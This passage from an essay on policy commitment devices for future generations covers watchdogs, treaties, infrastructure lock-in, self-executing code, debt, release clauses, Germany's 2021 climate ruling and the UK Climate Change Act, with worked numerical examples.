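The Welsh commissioner has much weaker powers under the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. Section 20 allows the commissioner to review what a public body does and make recommendations, and the body must publish a reply that explains any refusal to follow them. The commissioner cannot suspend a decision or take a public body to court. The first commissioner, whose budget never exceeded £1.8 million, used the review power twice. The office has used it again for a project called Ynni (Welsh for "energy"), described in Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026).

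Supporters of the Act often cite a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019 after the commissioner opposed it. The first minister said the Act had been instrumental. But ministers could have rejected such an expensive road for other reasons, and Averchenkova and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate the Act's effects from other causes. The effects are also uneven. Chalali notes that public bodies still lag in applying the Act to their financial planning, which matters because most long-term commitments need money.

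The Act has also given people outside government a reason to defend it. Price's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* reports that a seaweed farm used the Act to appeal successfully against a short-term licence. A company that would lose from repeal may object more effectively than an official whose job is at stake.

The Welsh office has now outlasted a change of governing party. After the election of May 2026, the commissioner, Derek Walker, began pressing the new government to plan 100 years ahead. *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026) says that some of the government's commitments reflect his recommendations, though he is not a neutral judge of his own influence. Two months later, the office released its *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (Future Generations Wales, 2026).

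So the offices that could delay parliament or go to court lost those powers, while the one that could only demand an explanation has kept its powers for ten years. This is weak evidence that power leads to abolition, because there are only three cases and Hungary reorganised all its ombudsmen at once. But the two abolitions do show that these offices were easy to abolish, even though they made the future harder to ignore. A government may not even need to abolish such an office. Tunisia passed a law in 2019 to create a commission for the rights of future generations, but has largely failed to put the law into practice.

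### Treaties and networks of private standards

Everything described so far binds a single country. Under a treaty, foreign governments might also notice a breach and respond, for example by retaliating over trade or by doing less themselves. A treaty is slow to set up because every member must consent, and countries that dislike strict penalties can stay out.

Negotiators often deal with this by leaving out the strict terms. Levy observes that the 2015 Paris Agreement obliges countries to submit climate targets but does not itself set specific binding ones. Members can also leave. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol with effect from 2012. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice again in January 2025. Other members could have retaliated, but that would have hurt their own exporters and consumers, and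 each could hope that another member would do it. A treaty may be stronger in countries whose constitutions give international law a high rank, because domestic courts can then enforce it.

Perez thinks that treaties handle long-term global risks poorly because they depend on consent, and he looks to private standards instead. These are rules that companies adopt voluntarily, such as the Equator Principles, which banks use to manage the environmental and social risks of large projects, or the net-zero standard of the Science Based Targets initiative. He argues that such standards gain authority by forming a network. Their texts describe them as binding and cite both treaties and one another. With Ofir Stegmann, he counted 472 citations among 41 private standards and 92 treaty instruments. He thinks a body embedded in such a network would find it hard to weaken its own rules.

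Investors, customers, auditors and campaigners would have to enforce the standard by avoiding companies that leave or cheat. The number of citations doesn't measure whether they will. A standard at the centre of a dense network can still lose its members if they can leave without consequences. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050, lost the largest American banks within about a month around the end of 2024, after political attacks on climate pledges. It closed in October 2025.

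These standards also bind companies rather than governments. They could still restrain a government indirectly, since firms that have spent heavily to meet a standard may oppose a law that helps competitors that haven't. They are of little use for tasks that only a state can carry out.

### Buildings and technology

Perez's "physical constitutionalization" means building a policy into something that is expensive to remove. In his example, a mayor who wants to slow traffic can lower the speed limit, but the next mayor can raise it again with a signature. If the mayor instead installs speed bumps, as Jorge Elorza did in Providence, Rhode Island, a successor has to pay to have them removed. No court or watchdog has to enforce the policy, because reversing it automatically costs money.

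Perez also compares two ways of supporting music lessons. As mayor of New York, Michael Bloomberg made rules that required schools to teach music, and rated principals on the results. The city council in Orange, Australia, decided to build a new conservatorium, which its mayor expected to serve the city for generations. Perez thinks the building would be much harder to get rid of than the rules.

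But the building protects only part of the policy. A later council could leave the conservatorium standing and still save money by dismissing the teachers and renting out the rooms. The number of people who use it may prevent this. The city's existing music school already had more than 1,400 enrolments, and parents can notice if their children lose lessons and vote against the council. A designer who wants a building to last should therefore pay as much attention to who will use it as to how solid it is.

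Technology can reduce a later government's temptation to abandon climate policy. Suppose coal power costs 50 per unit and power from a new wind farm costs 60. A successor who doesn't care about the climate saves 10 by choosing coal. If the present government has already built the wind farm, the successor pays only its running costs, say 10, and would lose 40 by switching to coal. If research brings the full cost of wind power down to 45, wind becomes the cheaper choice even for governments that have built no wind farms, including those abroad that never made a climate commitment.

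The economist Bård Harstad has analysed this use of technology in his work on time inconsistency. A government that expects its successors to pollute more than it would like has an extra reason to invest in clean technology, because the investment will make them want to pollute less. Suppose an investment costs 12, saves 10 in fuel and leads a successor to avoid 5 in climate damage. The total benefit is 15, so the investment is worth making. If the successor would have avoided the damage anyway, the investment saves only the 10 in fuel, which is less than its cost. Distrust of later governments therefore makes this kind of spending more attractive, whereas it made the half-finished tunnel less attractive.

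The effect lasts only while the clean option stays cheaper. If falling demand makes coal very cheap, a later government may be tempted to return to it, and one that needs votes in mining towns might subsidise coal even at a loss. For other tasks, such as inspecting dams or searching for asteroids, doing nothing will always be cheaper in the short run. Better instruments can lower the cost of this work, which reduces but does not remove the temptation to skip it.

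### Self-executing code

Perez's most speculative device, which he calls "algorithmic constitutionalization", relies on software that carries out a commitment automatically and is hard to change. He starts from Stickk, a website where people make contracts with themselves. A user who wants to stop smoking stakes a sum of money and can name a referee. She loses the stake if she or the referee reports that she has failed, or if she doesn't file a report that is due. The money then goes to a recipient she has chosen, such as a charity.

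She can get around the contract by lying and choosing a lenient referee. Perez imagines a stricter version in which sensors check her behaviour, the contract is irrevocable and the payment is automatic. The chance of punishment would then be close to 100%.

A state could try the same thing by locking up £1 billion that software would give away if national emissions exceeded a target. The software could transfer the money, but it could not close a power station, pass a budget or make a minister obey. If burning more coal were worth £3 billion to a later government, it could accept the loss of the £1 billion and burn the coal. A deposit of more than £3 billion might deter it, but the present government would have to raise that money and leave it untouched for decades.

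States can also interfere with what the code depends on. Parliament could order a domestic bank to return the deposit, or change how officials measure emissions so that the software receives a figure below the limit. Keeping the money abroad and using foreign sensors would make this harder, but the commitment would then depend on another state refusing to help Parliament undo it. Software removes the need to trust whoever makes the payment, but people must still trust whoever controls the money, the measurements and the police.

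Even code that is supposed to be unchangeable can be overridden if enough of the people who run it act together. In 2016 a hacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum network, and diverted almost a third of its money. Most of the network's participants then, with good reason, adopted a new version of the shared record that returned the money to investors.

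### Letting later beneficiaries pay

In the worked example of polluting generations, the first generation had no reason to stop polluting because its successors could not pay it. Public debt offers a way for them to pay. The philosopher John Broome has argued that people today could cut emissions without sacrifice if they left their successors less of other things in exchange for a better climate.

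Suppose emissions cuts cost the present generation 10 and are worth 30 to its successors. The government borrows 12, spends 10 on the cuts and gives the other 2 to its citizens. Successors repay 20, including interest, and are still 10 better off than if the present generation had done nothing. People now alive lend the 12 by buying government bonds instead of investing in factories, and later sell the bonds to younger savers. The successors therefore inherit fewer factories and more debt, but less climate damage.

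In 2021, the economist Laurence Kotlikoff and his colleagues studied a similar arrangement in a model with many overlapping generations. They found that every generation could gain from a carbon tax combined with payments from later generations to earlier ones. Without those payments, the tax leaves some people now alive worse off.

The arrangement relies on later governments to repay the debt. They have a fairly strong reason to, since a government that defaults finds it harder to borrow again, and its own citizens' pension funds may hold the bonds. But repaying the debt does not oblige them to continue the climate policy. If a later government reverses the cuts, its citizens still owe the 20 and get nothing for it. The present government could also borrow in the name of the climate and spend the money on tax cuts. Debt therefore works best when it pays for something difficult to reverse,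 such as closing a mine for good or developing a cheaper technology. A constitutional limit on borrowing could prevent a government from using the arrangement. The arrangement also means paying polluters to stop, which many people will consider unfair.

Kotlikoff, Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson proposed a different financial device in 1988. They treated a social contract, meaning a rule that benefits whoever lives under it, as an asset that the old sell to the young. The old obey the rule because breaking it would leave them with nothing to sell.

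Suppose the old would gain 10 by breaking the rule but could sell it intact to the young for 12. They then do better by keeping it. The young are willing to pay 12 because the rule gives them protection worth 5 during their own lives and they expect to sell it for 12 when they are old. Buying the rule must also be cheaper for them than writing a new one. If the young doubted that the next generation would buy it, they would pay no more than 5, and the old would do better to break it. The price therefore depends on each generation expecting the next to buy, much as a pension depends on future workers.

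Laws are not sold on a market, so a government would have to make the payment in another form, such as pensions that depend on what the old have done for the young, as in Rangel's work. The device does not restrain a government that expects to lose the next election and has nothing to sell.

### Comparing the devices

The right device depends partly on why a later government would abandon the policy. If it shares its predecessor's aims but is tempted by a short-term gain, a watchdog and some bad publicity may be enough. If it has different aims, it will look for the easiest way out, so it is worth combining devices that fail in different ways. For example, a government that would gain 10 by abandoning the policy and lose 7 by neutralising the watchdog would still come out ahead. If a cheaper clean technology reduced the gain to 6, neutralising the watchdog would no longer be worthwhile, and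 even a weak watchdog would be enough.

The ratings in the table are rough judgements, and a country's courts, politics and finances could change any of them.

| Device | Cost to set up | Strength | Reach across borders | How successors can reverse it | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Constitutional clause** | Usually high | High if it is precise and courts are independent | None | A special majority or a new constitution | Governments obeying courts |
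| **Statute with a watchdog** | Moderate | Moderate, rising with the watchdog's reputation | Little | An ordinary majority, budget cuts or empty seats | Voters noticing and caring |
| **Office for future generations** | Low to moderate | Low | Little | Usually an ordinary majority | Parliament tolerating criticism |
| **Treaty** | High | Low to moderate | Wide, among members | Notice of withdrawal | Other states responding to a breach |
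| **Network of private standards** | Low for governments | Low | Wide | Companies leave | Investors and customers punishing those who leave |
| **Building or other structure** | High | High for the structure, lower for its use | Little | Demolition, or cutting the running costs | Successors paying for upkeep |
| **Cheaper technology** | High and uncertain | High while it stays cheaper | Wide | Subsidies for the old technology | Relative prices |
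| **Self-executing code** | Moderate, plus the deposit | High over money it holds, low over policy | Wide in principle | Seizing the money or changing the measurements | The state not interfering |
| **Debt** | Low at first, with repayment later | High for repayment, low for the policy | Possible through international lending | Default, or dropping the policy and keeping the debt | Successors repaying and continuing |
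| **Social contract sold to the young** | Hard to estimate | Depends on expected buyers | Little | Breaking the rule and giving up the sale | Each generation expecting the next to buy |

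## Setting limits and exits for binding commitments

A commitment that stops a selfish future government from abandoning a policy can also stop one that has good reason to change it. The people the commitment binds had no say in adopting it, and they may know more than those who did, because they can see how the danger has developed and what burdens the policy has imposed. Their lack of a say is an objection even if the commitment was wise, since people can reasonably want to choose the rules they live under.

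### The case against binding successors

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is the right to use property and keep what it yields, without using it up. He reasoned that the dead have no rights over the earth, so no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law.

Jefferson also calculated how long a law could rightfully last. French mortality tables implied that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, most of the people who had made a law would be dead, and enforcing it would be "an act of force and not of right". He thought an expiry date was better than a power of repeal, because factions, bribery and unfair representation could keep a law in place long after most people had turned against it. Entrenchment adds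 to these obstacles by deliberately making laws harder to repeal.

The comparison with Ulysses suggests that people can bind themselves without losing their freedom. The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy, writing in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* (2016), gives the example of a man who hands a friend his phone before he starts drinking so he can't ring his ex-wife. If the friend later refuses to give it back, she is carrying out his own decision, made while sober.

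The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1999 that constitutions rarely work like this. He imagined a believer who settles her religious doubts, locks up her theology books and gives the key to a friend, then asks for it back when the doubts return. She is sober and has thought again, so a friend who keeps the key is taking sides in an argument she is still having with herself. Political disagreements are usually more like hers. A later majority that wants to drop a climate law may have weighed the evidence carefully and reached a different conclusion. Someone also has to interpret the rule, so a constitution often replaces the later majority's judgement with that of a few judges.

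Perez connects the objection with the economist Viktor Vanberg's idea of citizen sovereignty. Vanberg holds that a state should serve its citizens' common interests, much as firms under consumer sovereignty have to serve what their customers want. Perez takes the ideal to mean that each generation should make its own choices. But Vanberg also thinks that citizens can gain by accepting rules that limit them all, so his standard allows some binding rules. It requires that the people living under a rule could agree to it, which is hard to establish for people who do not exist yet.

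### Replies to the objection

Jefferson's scheme would not give everyone a say either. In the same issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review, Shai Agmon points out that two groups would still live under laws they had not accepted: those who voted against them, and those who came of age after the vote. If the voting age is 18 and the constitution is renewed every 19 years, just before each renewal nobody aged 18 to 36 will have voted on it.

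James Madison, who received the letter, replied that the living inherit what the dead have built as well as the land itself. According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, he argued that people who benefit from these improvements owe something in return, and can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. This argument supports asking successors to maintain a sea wall that protects them, but it gives them less reason to obey predecessors who left them mainly with damage.

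The political theorist Stephen Holmes argued in 1988 that some rules create the freedom they seem to restrict. A majority cannot decide anything unless a rule already settles who can vote and how to count the votes. Holmes added that a constitution can protect distant successors from nearer ones. In the worked example of polluting generations, the second generation loses 10 if a rule stops it from polluting, but the rule spares the third and fourth 15 each. Anyone who defends the second generation's freedom to choose has to explain why it outweighs the freedom of the third and fourth.

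Holmes's first argument applies mainly to the rules of democracy itself. A law that fixes spending on sea walls for 80 years doesn't help a country hold elections, so its justification has to come from the second argument, which depends on how much harm the law would prevent.

In 1979 the social theorist Jon Elster did much to popularise the comparison between binding commitments and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. He defended binding as a protection against passion and time inconsistency. For instance, a majority may know that in a panic it would want to lock up its opponents, and so forbid this in advance. By 2000 he had become more doubtful, because a society is made up of groups with different interests, and the group that writes a constitution may simply want to bind its opponents. He also noted that people often write constitutions during upheavals, when they are least likely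 to be clear-headed.

Elster's doubt is most serious for distant birth cohorts, who are always different people from those making the commitment. Successive governments answer to many of the same voters, so a commitment between them can be partly self-binding. One sign that it is self-binding is that the government adopting it accepts its share of the cost immediately.

Jefferson did not think the living could leave whatever they liked to their successors. He imagined a French king who borrowed from lenders in Genoa and promised to pay nothing for 19 years, then 12.5% a year forever. This is roughly equivalent to a loan at 5%, but most of the borrowers would pay nothing because they would be dead before payments began. Jefferson thought the next generation owed the lenders nothing. But successors can't refuse to inherit a damaged climate as they can refuse to pay a bank.

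### The German climate decision

Germany's Climate Change Act of December 2019 required emissions to fall by at least 55% from their 1990 level by 2030. It set annual limits up to that year but none for later. Several people, some of them very young, complained that it violated their constitutional rights. The court ruled in March 2021, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) summarises its reasoning:

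1. Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly for the sake of future generations. This includes a duty to bring Germany to climate neutrality, the point at which it adds no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes. Parliament had defined the climate goal as keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C.
2. Because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, a temperature limit implies a roughly fixed total of further emissions, or budget, which can be divided between countries.
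3. The emissions allowed before 2030 would use up most of Germany's share, as the German Advisory Council on the Environment had calculated it.
4. Germans would then have to cut the rest very quickly. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so the cuts could restrict practically every kind of freedom.
5. Nobody can take back the emissions, so the Act was already restricting freedom after 2030. Parliament had to spread the burden over time in a proportionate way, and it had not taken enough precautions to do so.

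A slow start on cutting emissions forces faster cuts later. Suppose a country emits 8 units a year in 2020 and has a total budget of 70. If it cuts its emissions by 0.4 a year, it will have used 60 units by 2030 and will still be emitting 4 a year. To stay within the remaining 10 units, it must then cut by 0.8 a year, twice as fast, and reach zero in 2035. If it had cut by 0.46 a year from the start, it could have kept to that pace and continued emitting until 2037.

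The court ordered parliament to set out by the end of 2022 how emissions would fall after 2030. It did not find the 2030 target unconstitutional, and it rejected the claim that the state had failed to protect the complainants from climate change. Parliament amended the Act within months, raising the 2030 target to 65% and bringing forward climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

The decision applies the democratic objection to inaction as well, because a government that does nothing also binds its successors. Later Germans can change their constitution with a two-thirds majority in both houses, but they cannot undo past emissions by a vote. Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023) describes the result as a right to a proportional distribution of freedom over time.

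The restrictions after 2030 come partly from Article 20a, which an earlier parliament added in 1994, so the court was enforcing an existing commitment. A country with no such clause might not reach the same result. Later Germans could repeal the article and go on emitting, but they would then suffer more from warming, so they would lose something either way. The successful complainants were alive and expected to live through the 2030s, so the court did not have to decide what rights unborn people have, though it said that the state can have a duty to protect future generations.

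The argument applies to another danger only if present choices use up something that successors can't replace. Antibiotics partly meet this condition. Heavy use helps bacteria become resistant and leaves later patients with fewer drugs that work, but researchers may find new drugs, so there is no fixed budget. A government that skips a year of dam inspections uses up nothing, and its successor can resume them unless the dam has failed in the meantime. Successors must also be unable to reasonably refuse the burden, and somebody must be able to estimate it well enough to tell a fair share from an unfair one.

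Even where the argument carries over, it supports less than advocates of commitment devices may want. The German court told the parliament then in office to do more of the work and plan ahead. Its ruling supports limiting the burdens a government leaves to its successors, but not dictating which power stations or taxes they must use.

### Comparing the exits

A release clause sets out in advance when and how successors may change or end a commitment. The table compares five kinds.

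| Exit | If nobody acts | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunset clause** | The commitment ends on a fixed date | The policy may soon be out of date | Deadlock can end a policy that most people want |
| **Scheduled review** | The commitment continues | New information arrives steadily | Governments can ignore the findings |
| **Supermajority** | The commitment continues | Small or brief majorities are the main threat | A minority can preserve a bad rule |
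| **Trigger tied to evidence** | The commitment continues | The facts may change | Governments can influence the evidence |
| **Periodic convention** | Depends on the design | Values may change | It can reopen rules that work well |

A sunset clause comes closest to Jefferson's proposal. Suppose that in each five-year term there is a 90% chance that a majority wants to keep a policy, a 5% chance that a majority wants to end it, and a 5% chance of deadlock. Under an ordinary law, the policy survives a deadlock, so it has a 95% chance of surviving each term and a 44% chance of lasting 16 terms. If it expires every term unless parliament renews it, those chances fall to 90% and 19%. If it needs renewal only every 30 years, its chance of lasting 16 terms is about 40%, only slightly lower than under an ordinary law.

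González-Ricoy nevertheless thinks the problems with sunset clauses are probably insurmountable for rules meant to protect future generations. People will invest in a long task only if they expect the rule to remain stable, and an expiry date gives them a reason to doubt it. In the 25th year of a 30-year rule, for example, a company may put off building a clean steelworks. He adds that compulsory expiry limits later people's freedom, because they must go through a burdensome process to keep a rule they already like. A scheduled debate may also be less thorough than one that citizens have demanded.

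The first objection is strong for constitutional rules that investors have to rely on, but weaker for a research programme that its funders can judge every few years, particularly if pausing it for a year would not waste the earlier work.

A scheduled review avoids the risk of accidental expiry. The German court thought the 2019 Act scheduled too few reviews, because it required the government to draw up a new plan only once, in 2025. The court said parliament had to specify at least how often later plans were due. Such reviews can tighten a commitment as well as relax it.

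A supermajority rule does more to restrain a government that wants to leave, but it can block leaving for good reasons as well as bad ones. If leaving requires two thirds of legislators and only 60% vote for it, the policy continues even if they have convincing evidence that it is useless. Sweden relies on delay instead, normally requiring two votes with an election in between to change its constitution. This gives people time to reconsider without letting a minority of legislators block a change indefinitely.

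González-Ricoy is more favourable to periodic constitutional conventions, as long as the old rule stays in force unless both the convention and the voters agree to replace it. His other conditions are demanding. Ordinary citizens, rather than members of parliament, would draft the changes. The organisers would either choose these citizens by lot, with some seats reserved for minorities and advice from experts, or hold proportional elections. The public would then have a national holiday on which they were paid to discuss the proposal, followed by a referendum with a minimum turnout.

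About 14 American states regularly ask voters whether to hold a constitutional convention, a weaker requirement than the compulsory meeting he has in mind. New York asks every 20 years, and its voters said no in 1997 and 2017. A convention there could have reopened any part of the state constitution, including the ban on logging in the state forest preserve.

### A release clause based on evidence

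A law might require a country to raise its sea barriers every ten years until 2110, but let a government stop if new evidence shows that the sea will rise much less than scientists expected. This exit clause partly answers the democratic objection, because later governments wouldn't have to act on forecasts they know are wrong. Its value depends largely on who certifies the evidence.

If the responsible minister can decide whether an exit clause applies, the clause hardly restrains the government. Judges are more independent, but few could evaluate a model of melting ice. A scientific panel has the knowledge to do so, but a government may appoint its members or fund its work. An international body is harder to influence, but may not study the relevant stretch of coast.

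Germany divides a similar job between several bodies. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates the global budget and states how uncertain the estimate is. The German Advisory Council works out a national share, parliament decides what to do, and the Federal Constitutional Court can review the decision. The court thought the Council's figure too uncertain to use as an exact limit, but held that parliament must take account of even mere indications of serious or irreversible harm if they are reliable enough.

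Even an honest panel makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the barriers have become unnecessary, and the panel judges correctly 90% of the time whether or not they have. The chance of a correct release is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, and the chance of a mistaken one is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, so half of all releases would be mistakes.

If a second panel must also agree, and its errors are independent of the first panel's, the chance of a correct release falls to 8.1%, but the chance of a mistaken one falls to 0.9%, so nine releases in ten are correct. However, the country also fails to stop in 19% of the cases where it should, compared with 10% with one panel. If the same minister appoints both panels, their errors won't be independent and the second adds little.

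A government could also put the question to a fresh panel every year until one says yes. If each panel has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so within five years. The government could also choose a more convenient question, such as how far the sea will rise by 2050 instead of 2110, or stop paying for the tide gauges that produce unwelcome readings. The law can make these tactics harder by fixing the measurement and the date, limiting how often a government may apply, and letting bodies outside its control appoint the panels. It should also require the evidence to be public and leave time for a challenge before work stops.

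How sure the panels must be depends on the loss from each mistake. Suppose continuing unnecessarily causes a loss of 1 and stopping by mistake causes an expected loss of 20. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the chance that the danger has passed is above 20/21, or about 95%. If a later government could restart the work at little cost, stopping by mistake would do less harm and the standard could be lower. Suspending the work for ten years may therefore be better than ending it.

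A future government may accept the forecast but prefer to move people inland and let the coast flood. No panel can certify that this preference is correct, so the law also needs a political exit, such as a supermajority vote or two votes with an election between them.

### A global convention and its critics

Gardiner thinks separate rules for separate dangers miss the larger problem, the tyranny of the contemporary. Gardiner proposes a global constitutional convention to recommend institutions to counter it. The convention would consider all serious threats between generations and would mainly propose permanent bodies. People who will live in different periods would have separate representatives, looking ahead at least centuries and probably millennia. The convention and existing institutions would be partly accountable to one another.

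He argues that less ambitious reforms may also lead to something much like his convention. If every country created a parliamentary chamber for future generations, the chambers would still have to send delegates to a joint meeting to deal with global dangers.

The philosopher Anja Karnein objects to such open-ended mandates. Gardiner quotes her fear that they may lose focus or give too much power to present people's ideas of what future people want. She would give institutions specific goals, and thinks it fairly clear which policies threaten permanent devastation. Her threshold is a world that forces future generations to spend most of their creative energies, permanently, on avoiding a disaster that their predecessors caused. Short of that, she thinks, they can govern themselves when their time comes.

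Gardiner answers that people do not always recognise dangers so easily, and that scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely by luck. He also thinks the threshold permits obvious injustice. A generation could impose repeated lockdowns of two or three months on its successors, with short breaks, and the burden would not count as permanent. The squandering generation he imagines could run down everything it inherited, stop just short of the limit and claim to have done its duty.

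These examples suggest that people owe their successors more than Karnein's threshold requires. But an injustice doesn't necessarily justify a permanent institution with power over elected governments, so her view is more persuasive as a limit on that power. A watchdog that can only publish criticism might deal with squandering, while a body that can overrule a parliament should probably exist only if the danger is closer to her threshold. Her worry about representation also remains, because living people would have to choose the delegates for the year 3000, and nobody from that year could dismiss them.

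In *Global Climate Governance, Short-Termism, and the Vulnerability of Future Generations*, Caney suggests judging global reforms by their effectiveness, political legitimacy, justice and attainability. Attainability would be the hardest criterion for Gardiner's convention to meet, since states would have to accept limits on their own authority. Caney describes ten other proposals, including a UN high commissioner for future generations and a global citizens' assembly. Organisers tried a version of the assembly in 2021, with a core of 100 people chosen at random from around the world, but it could only make recommendations. Caney warns against dismissing a proposal because it looks utopian, since campaigns can change what people think is possible.

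### Perez's two constraints

In his Verfassungsblog post, Perez acknowledges that devices that lock in a policy have a "dark side". They can trap a society in an inefficient arrangement or preserve undemocratic institutions. He therefore sets two constraints on their use.

Before adopting a binding commitment, a society should deliberate more rigorously than it does over ordinary laws and consider the interests of future generations. Spain's constitutional limit on public debt would probably not have met this standard. Politicians drafted it in August 2011, when many people were on holiday, and parliament adopted it with little discussion and no referendum. The standard is also a reason not to let a bare majority adopt a commitment that its successors need a larger majority to undo. But even careful deliberation doesn't give future generations a vote, so they still need a way out of the commitment.

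Perez's other constraint is that every such device should include a mechanism for release. But a government that merely wants the money can try to use the same exit. Making a favourable scientific certificate easy to obtain would weaken the device as surely as cutting a watchdog's budget. Independent certification matters so much because the exit has to be easy for a government with a good reason to leave, but hard for any other.

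He thinks release is probably hardest to arrange for commitments written in software. Courts, parliaments and protesters can put pressure on an official who is carrying out a bad law, but a program that runs automatically will continue regardless. Its designers can give an independent panel the power to suspend it, but they must do so before it starts. If they forget, successors may have to persuade most of the people who run the network to replace the program, as Ethereum's users did after the theft from The DAO.

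## Applying the tests to climate change

Each generation has an incentive to defer action on climate change, but a weaker one than in Gardiner's model, because some of the harm from carbon dioxide occurs while the people who emitted it are still alive. The climate scientists Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira estimated in 2014 that the warming from a single release of carbon dioxide peaks after about ten years. Most of that warming then lasts for centuries.

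### When the harm arrives, and for whom

Suppose a tonne emitted in 2026 reaches its full warming effect in 2036 and this warming holds steady for the next 290 years. The table shows how much of that warming people of different ages will live through if they all die at 85.

| Age in 2026 | Years lived with the full warming | Share of the 290 years |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10 | 3% |
| 40 | 35 | 12% |
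| Newborn | 75 | 26% |

Even a newborn will live through only about a quarter of the warming. The calculation also overstates the present generation's share of the harm, because it treats every year of warming as equally harmful and the sea responds much more slowly than the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expects the sea to rise by 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years even if warming stops at 1.5°C. On its lowest emissions path, only about 0.3 to 0.55 metres of that rise would come by 2100.

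Still, today's young already bear part of the harm. People have warmed the world by roughly 1.4°C. Wim Thiery and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a child born in 2020 would live through about seven times as many heatwaves as someone born in 1960, if governments did no more than they had pledged by then. Climate change harms older voters too. Britain's climate minister said the summer of 2026 brought four heatwaves and deadly wildfires, according to AFP's *La décarbonation, une nécessité et aussi une bonne stratégie, estime Londres* (2026).

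The answers to the test's remaining questions are mixed. People create this risk through things they enjoy, such as driving, heating and eating beef. Delay also makes the task harder. The world emits about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which adds roughly 0.02°C of warming. If every government failed to act for a five-year term, that would add nearly 0.1°C that no later government could cheaply remove.

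People in 2100 will probably be richer than people today, about three times as rich if incomes grow by 1.5% a year. This is a good argument against spending without limit to prevent future harm. It is weaker for farmers on low-lying deltas, whose descendants may not share in that growth, and for harms that money cannot reverse, such as the loss of an ice sheet. Voters can punish a government that does too little by removing it, but people born in 2100 cannot punish the voters of 2026.

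### The part between countries and the part between generations

Most of the harm from a country's emissions falls on foreigners. A made-up example shows how this combines with the harm to people not yet born. In this example, a tonne of emissions does 100 units of harm, 12 of them to people alive today. A small country bears 1% of all the harm, and a large one bears 15%.

| Whose harm the government counts | Small country | Large country |
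|---|---|---|
| Its own living citizens | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Its own citizens, living and future | 1 | 15 |
| Everyone alive today, anywhere | 12 | 12 |
| Everyone, living and future | 100 | 100 |

If avoiding the tonne costs 5, neither government will act if it counts only its living citizens. The large country will act if it also counts its future citizens. The small country won't act unless its own cut leads others to cut as well, however much it values its future citizens.

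Britain emits less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide, and New Zealand emits far less. A law that binds their later governments therefore benefits their own citizens mainly through its influence abroad, whether by setting an example, making a treaty easier to agree or helping to lower the price of clean technology. Perez's post for Verfassungsblog cites a count of 56 countries with direct climate laws, covering 53% of emissions in 2020. It is much harder to establish how many of them passed a law because Britain had done so.

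### What cheap clean energy has changed

The example's cost of 5 is no longer realistic for much of the world's electricity. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that 91% of the new renewable power capacity commissioned in 2024 was cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Where avoiding a tonne of emissions saves money, avoiding it is the better choice in every row of the table, so there is no dilemma for that tonne.

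Solar panels became cheap largely because governments subsidised them when they were expensive and manufacturers learned from making more of them. The fall in price is therefore not a reason for earlier governments to have waited.

Cheap power has also turned part of the problem between cohorts into one between successive governments. Wind farms, heat pumps and electric cars cost more upfront but less to run. In 2025 Britain's Climate Change Committee, the government's independent adviser, put the net cost of reaching the 2050 target at about 0.2% of national income a year on average, with net savings beginning around 2040. A government in the late 2020s pays for the investment and a later one takes credit for the lower bills, but many of the same voters will live through both.

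Some emissions have no such remedy yet. New Zealand got 93% of its electricity from renewable sources in the year to June 2026, up from 85.6% a year earlier, the Otago Daily Times' *Emissions fall as fuel prices deter Kiwi motorists* reports. But its methane emissions, which come mostly from farm animals, barely changed during the June quarter, even as a fuel crisis cut carbon dioxide emissions by nearly 5%.

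### How the British act works

Perez offered the British and New Zealand acts as examples of commitment without a constitution. The British act, the Climate Change Act 2008, works through a chain of duties:

1. Section 1 requires the responsible minister to ensure that Britain's net emissions in 2050 are at least 100% below their 1990 level. The original figure was 80%, and Parliament raised it in 2019.
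2. Ministers set a legal limit on emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period. They must do so about 12 years ahead, so the budget for 2038 to 2042 was due by the end of June 2026.
3. The Climate Change Committee advises on the level of each budget. Ministers can choose a different one, but they have to publish their reasons.
4. Ministers must prepare policies for meeting the budgets and present them to Parliament.
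5. The committee reports to Parliament on progress every year, and the government must reply.
6. If emissions exceed a budget, ministers have to tell Parliament how they will make up for the excess in later periods.

The 12-year gap gives companies time to plan, but it also lets ministers set strict budgets that later governments will have to meet. In this they resemble the player who buys Solar and then takes a unit of fuel for herself. The act partly corrects for this because each government also inherits budgets from its predecessors and must publish a plan for meeting them.

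The act also contains a release clause. Under section 2, ministers can change the 2050 percentage only if there have been significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy. They must first obtain the committee's advice, and both houses of Parliament must approve the change. A government cannot use this clause merely because it finds the target expensive, though it can ask Parliament to repeal the whole act by a simple majority.

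Courts enforce the procedure more readily than the result. In May 2024 the High Court ruled that the minister had acted unlawfully in approving the government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets. Linklaters' *UK High Court rules approval of government’s Carbon Budget Delivery Plan was* explains that either he had assumed, without enough evidence, that every policy would deliver in full, or officials had given him too little information to judge which policies might fall short. Firstpost's *High Court deems Britain’s climate action plan unlawful* (2024) notes that the government had to produce a new plan for the second time.

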